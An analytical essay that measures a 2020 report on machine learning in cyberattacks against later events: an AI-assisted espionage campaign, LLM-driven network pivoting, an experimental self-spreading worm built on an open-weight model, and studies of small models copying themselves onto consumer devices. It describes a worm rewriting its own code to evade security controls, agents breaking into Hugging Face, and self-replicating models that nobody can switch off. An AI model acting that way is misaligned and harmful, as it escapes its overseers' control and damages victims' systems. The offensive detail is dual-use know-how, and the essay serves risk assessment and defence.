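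Researchers had worked on this idea since at least 2005, mostly on pivoting. They gave a program a set of exploits and trained it to find its way across a simulated network. Many of these programs needed a complete map of the network, or the exact odds that each exploit would work, and a real intruder has neither. Newer ones could work without the map, but the computation needed to choose well grew quickly with the size of the network. With 100 machines and 50 exploits, for example, a program has 5,000 combinations to compare at each move. One proposal had one program choose the machine and another choose the exploit, which would reduce the options to 150.

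It was also unclear how much data a realistic simulation would require. If it required detailed knowledge of the target, the attacker would again have to break in first.

Buchanan and colleagues nevertheless thought it "imprudent" to rule out a usable system within a few years, because experts had underestimated reinforcement learning before. Some had thought that victory over the best human Go players was a decade away, and it came in less than two years. Observers then predicted that StarCraft II would take five years. The report says that a program reached grandmaster level 18 months later, but the articles in its footnotes date from August 2017 and October 2019, about 26 months apart, which is still less than half the predicted time. These examples are a good reason not to rule out such a system but a weaker reason to expect one, because games come with a perfect simulator and a score,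 and computer networks have neither.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though people still made some of the most important decisions, such as approving the move from scouting to breaking in. People also had to check Claude's output, which included false results such as login details that did not work. Even so, Claude did much of the quick reasoning inside a network that the report had reserved for "a human on the keyboard".

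Later models need less help, at least in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has built two simulations of multi-step attacks, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

Buchanan and colleagues were right to keep the possibility open, but they imagined a program that would practise on simulated networks until it became good at intrusion. The agents that arrived are language models, which their developers had made better at tasks such as programming, partly through reinforcement learning. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos to hack, and that its abilities followed from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". The report deserves some credit for singling out reinforcement learning, which was part of the cause. But general knowledge of how computers and networks work was at least as important, and it removed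 the need to train on a detailed copy of the target.

The report discusses the forerunner of these agents, text generators such as GPT-3, in its pages on phishing. It treated them as a way to produce convincing fakes, and looked to reinforcement learning for strategy. It did not consider that a text generator might plan the attack as well as write the email. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan recalled concluding in 2019 and 2020 that AI could, at least in theory, help at every step of an operation, and said that Mythos had made this conclusion far more robust. The November 2020 report was more reserved, saying that machine learning might never matter for some parts of cyber operations.

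Buchanan and colleagues also looked to programs that play Go, and suggested that a reinforcement learning system might find strategies "that even the most advanced operators have missed". There is little sign of this yet. The spies of 2025 relied largely on existing tools. Carlini and colleagues describe the techniques in Mythos's exploits as well understood, although the flaws were new and the model combined them in new ways. They add that most human hackers reuse known techniques too. An agent that can do the same overnight, for a few thousand dollars or less, can be dangerous without inventing new techniques.

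## Self-propagating malware: what the report said and what has been shown since

NotPetya, the 2017 worm, also spread by existing techniques, using a password-stealing tool and a known flaw. It reached its first victims through the automatic updates of a tax program used throughout Ukraine. It encrypted the part of each disk that a computer needs to start and displayed a ransom message, but it could not reverse the encryption, so paying was useless.

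Buchanan and colleagues concluded from this case that machine learning might have little to offer for indiscriminate propagation, in which malicious code spreads to any machine it can infect. NotPetya had done enormous damage before most IT departments knew they were under attack. They argued that a state wanting similar destruction was unlikely to see a need for a more complicated method. They took a similar view of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that an attacker controls. Machine learning might help a botnet coordinate its attacks or learn from shared experience, but sophisticated attackers could already build large botnets quickly.

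Buchanan and colleagues saw more promise for machine learning in selective pivoting, in which an intruder moves only towards a chosen target. Choosing the next machine takes judgment, and every unnecessary infection gives defenders another chance to notice. Their forecast about reinforcement learning was mostly about this kind of movement, and their warning that machine learning will help malware spread applied only to it.

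The forecast about selective pivoting has held up well. Besides the espionage campaign of 2025, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites two systems built by other researchers, neither of which copies itself. Incalmo, which uses a language model to move through networks of many machines, succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments after its designers reorganised it around the cyber kill chain. ARTEMIS, a similar system, outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network.

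### Speed against control

A command and control channel lets an attacker correct mistakes, but waiting for instructions slows a worm down, and the messages can lead defenders to the sender. Buchanan and colleagues explain that a channel would have had both drawbacks for Morris's 1988 worm. Morris left it out, so he could not slow the worm down or call it off.

The makers of Agent.BTZ, which infected classified and unclassified American military networks in 2008, designed it more carefully, with an understanding of their target's networks. An infected computer copied the code to any USB drive that someone plugged in, and the drive then infected the next computer. This let the attackers take files even from machines with no direct connection to the internet. But the code also spread wherever people carried their drives, and it was still infecting computers around the world years later. Most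 of those infections were probably of little use to the attackers, and each gave somebody a chance to discover the operation.

Conficker, a worm that security researchers discovered in November 2008, did have a control channel that was advanced for its time. Its code generated 250 possible addresses a day at which it could receive commands, so defenders had trouble predicting which ones to block. By the time researchers discovered it, the worm had infected millions of machines, all instructed to contact a criminal website on 1 December. The surge of traffic brought the site down. Conficker went on infecting computers for years, but nobody used it for a meaningful operation again, possibly because it had spread too far and attracted too much attention.

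A control channel is not enough if a worm grows too large to use discreetly, as Conficker did. All three worms used ordinary automation, and machine learning played no part in their escape. Buchanan and colleagues expected most attackers to keep a control channel until they could reliably automate the essential steps of an attack. They added that attackers willing to take risks might do without one sooner, especially if software learned to pivot by itself.

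### A worm that devises its own attacks

In June 2026 Guan and colleagues described a worm that does pivot by itself. It uses an open-weight language model, published in 2025, that fits on a single graphics processor. The worm can run the model on suitable machines it has taken over, and its copies on weaker machines send their queries to those machines. The attacker therefore pays nothing for each new infection, and no AI company can stop the worm by closing an account. The researchers built the worm to test whether it was possible, kept it inside a sealed virtual network, and left important details out of their paper.

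They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a simulated company network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows machines and internet-connected devices, and the worm had no advance knowledge of their flaws or of how the network was laid out. On average it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. That is 70 percent and 62 percent of the network. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8 percent, but this is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws that the worm correctly identified.)

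Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code or made some other error in carrying it out. These failures mattered less because several copies could attack at once, and a later copy could try again where an earlier one had failed.

The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target as it explored the machine, planned an attack and wrote the code. NotPetya carried a ready-made attack and could repeat it as fast as the network allowed. The five-day figure may be optimistic, because in the main experiment a shared pool of processors ran the model and the worm did not have to install it on captured machines. When the researchers tested installation separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

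Defenders cannot stop Guan and colleagues' worm by patching one flaw, because it looks for whatever is wrong with each machine, such as outdated software on one and a default password on another. A conventional worm has a fixed list of attacks and can go no further once defenders have closed off all of them. NotPetya and WannaCry, another destructive worm from earlier in 2017, both used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

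The worm can also use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The researchers set up three extra machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave the worm the published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Organisations that take weeks to install patches could therefore be compromised even if they eventually install every one.

Guan and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast with older worms. They write that patching the fixed set of flaws a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. But NotPetya also used stolen passwords, and a patch does not keep out an intruder with a valid login. The new worm still differs from NotPetya because it can use any way of spreading it finds, rather than only two.

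The experiment was also much easier than a real attack. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, none had software to detect or block an intruder, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues say they were testing whether the worm could reason about individual flaws, not whether it could find rare weak machines in a well-maintained network or survive while defenders were hunting it. The worm needed five days to take over half of this undefended network, and a competent security team might find and remove it before then.

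The size of the model is another difficulty. Experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, commenting on a different experiment, pointed out that copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. This objection applies most to the largest models. Guan and colleagues' model fits in 80 gigabytes of memory, and most copies of their worm do not need to carry it because they can query a copy that has it.

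The 2020 judgment still looks right for a state that wants fast, unlimited destruction, since a five-day worm is a poor substitute for NotPetya. But Buchanan and colleagues considered only whether machine learning would help an attacker do what NotPetya had already done, not whether a worm could spread across machines with no flaw in common. Guan and colleagues' worm also blurs the report's distinction between indiscriminate and selective spread, because it tries to infect everything, as NotPetya did, but chooses its method for each machine, as a skilled intruder would. Guan and colleagues suggest that a state could combine this ability with careful selection of targets, though they did not test this.

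The new worm also changes the trade-off over control. It can select its next step without waiting for instructions from its author. Its copies communicate with one another, which gives defenders some traffic to look for, but there is no central machine they can remove to stop it. The author would have the same difficulty stopping it, unless the design included a way to do so.

Guan and colleagues' worm is also harder to predict than the older worms. Morris misjudged the effects of his code, but he had written the code himself, whereas this worm rewrote its own program on a few occasions to get around security controls on the machine it was using. The researchers had put their containment measures outside the machines that the worm could reach, and they checked its progress independently rather than trusting its records. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for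 sharing AI models. The 2020 report did not consider this kind of loss of control. OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments and restrictions on internet access, according to Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026).

### Are powerful exploits the bottleneck?

AI could also help somebody build a conventional worm, one that contains no machine learning. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, estimate how much damage this could do. They consider only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data.

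Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think either attack could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion with modest changes to the code. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which halted it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it still did severe harm elsewhere.

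"Automating Cyber Attacks" argues that the main obstacle to building such a worm is getting an "elite exploit", one that works on widely used software, gives the attacker high privileges and needs no action by the victim, such as opening an attachment. Its best evidence comes from 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. Building the two worms would have taken much longer if the rest of the work had been as hard as getting the exploits.

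This is good evidence that exploits were what the attackers of 2017 lacked. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because Halstead and Righetti attribute the recent major worms to states, which have skilled people for everything else. But they also point out that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, and some infected tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder. At least some individuals would probably try again if AI gave them the exploits.

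To estimate the danger, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were asked to imagine an AI model, free for anyone to download and without safeguards, that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit, each working alone for three months. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in this scenario as in one where AI stopped improving. The median estimate of total expected damage was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

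Halstead and Righetti also built a risk model that combines how many attackers could release a worm, how many would be willing to, and how much damage it would do. In the model, expected damage from the first major attack increases by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

These numbers are rough, and Halstead and Righetti present them as order-of-magnitude guides. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and they disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. They had also read an earlier version of the report, so their broad agreement with it about the size of the risk is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates independently.

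The scenario has become more plausible since the survey. The median expert expected AI to reach the required level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. But when they wrote, they did not think AI had met their condition, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available.

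If exploits are the bottleneck, machine learning that helps hackers find and exploit flaws also helps them make worms. Buchanan and colleagues expected it to help with finding and exploiting flaws, but did not consider that this could lead to more help with worms. The omission matters less if the report is read as being about states, which can already find exploits, buy them or, as in 2017, use leaked ones. AI would save a state some time and money without giving it a new ability. The omission matters more for individuals and small criminal groups, because the lack of an exploit may be the main thing preventing them from launching another NotPetya.

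Guan and colleagues' results suggest that exploits are not always the bottleneck. Their worm spread largely through published flaws, bad configuration and weak passwords, without discovering any new flaw in widely used software. A slow worm may need only a badly maintained network, though one meant to spread through well-maintained networks in hours probably needs an elite exploit.

### Internet-connected devices

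Many household and office devices, such as cameras, televisions and ovens, are online, and such devices are often badly maintained. Buchanan and colleagues called the spread of largely unsecured devices "a very real worry", but they explained in an endnote that they said little about it because they were not sure machine learning would significantly change how attackers targeted these devices.

Plenty of evidence supported that view, including two botnets that did not need AI to spread. Criminals had already used Mirai, malware with many later variants, to take over routers, security cameras and video recorders and flood websites with traffic. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, cites a more recent botnet, BADBOX 2.0, whose operators used consumer devices to route other people's traffic through the owners' internet connections.

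The warning in Arntz's title came from Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October. They think small AI models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across such devices. Unlike ordinary malware, such a worm could work out how to use a device its author had never seen. In one of their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

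*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of the other experiments. In one, the researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly. In the other, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and told it to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but not the whole sequence.

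So the model that could spread was too large for the devices, and smaller models that fit could not complete the process. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Leaving notes for later copies also helped small models with one part of the job, setting up the model on a new machine. Their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. This is a simple version of the learning from shared experience that Buchanan and colleagues thought machine learning might bring to botnets.

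Even if small models do catch up by then, the test was easy. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, complained on X that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines open, without passwords. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote. Many real devices are also badly protected, so the open machines are less artificial than Kurtzer implies. But as Arntz observes, large file transfers and constant communication between devices could expose a real worm, and weak processors could slow it down.

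Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to be slow, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days. They are more concerned that nobody could switch it off from a central point. That problem is not entirely new, since later versions of Conficker already let infected machines pass updates to one another. Slow growth would not make the worm harmless. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become a million in about two months, provided there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody intervened. A criminal who only wants a botnet can get one much faster with ordinary malware, so the endnote is still a reasonable guide to what most attackers need.
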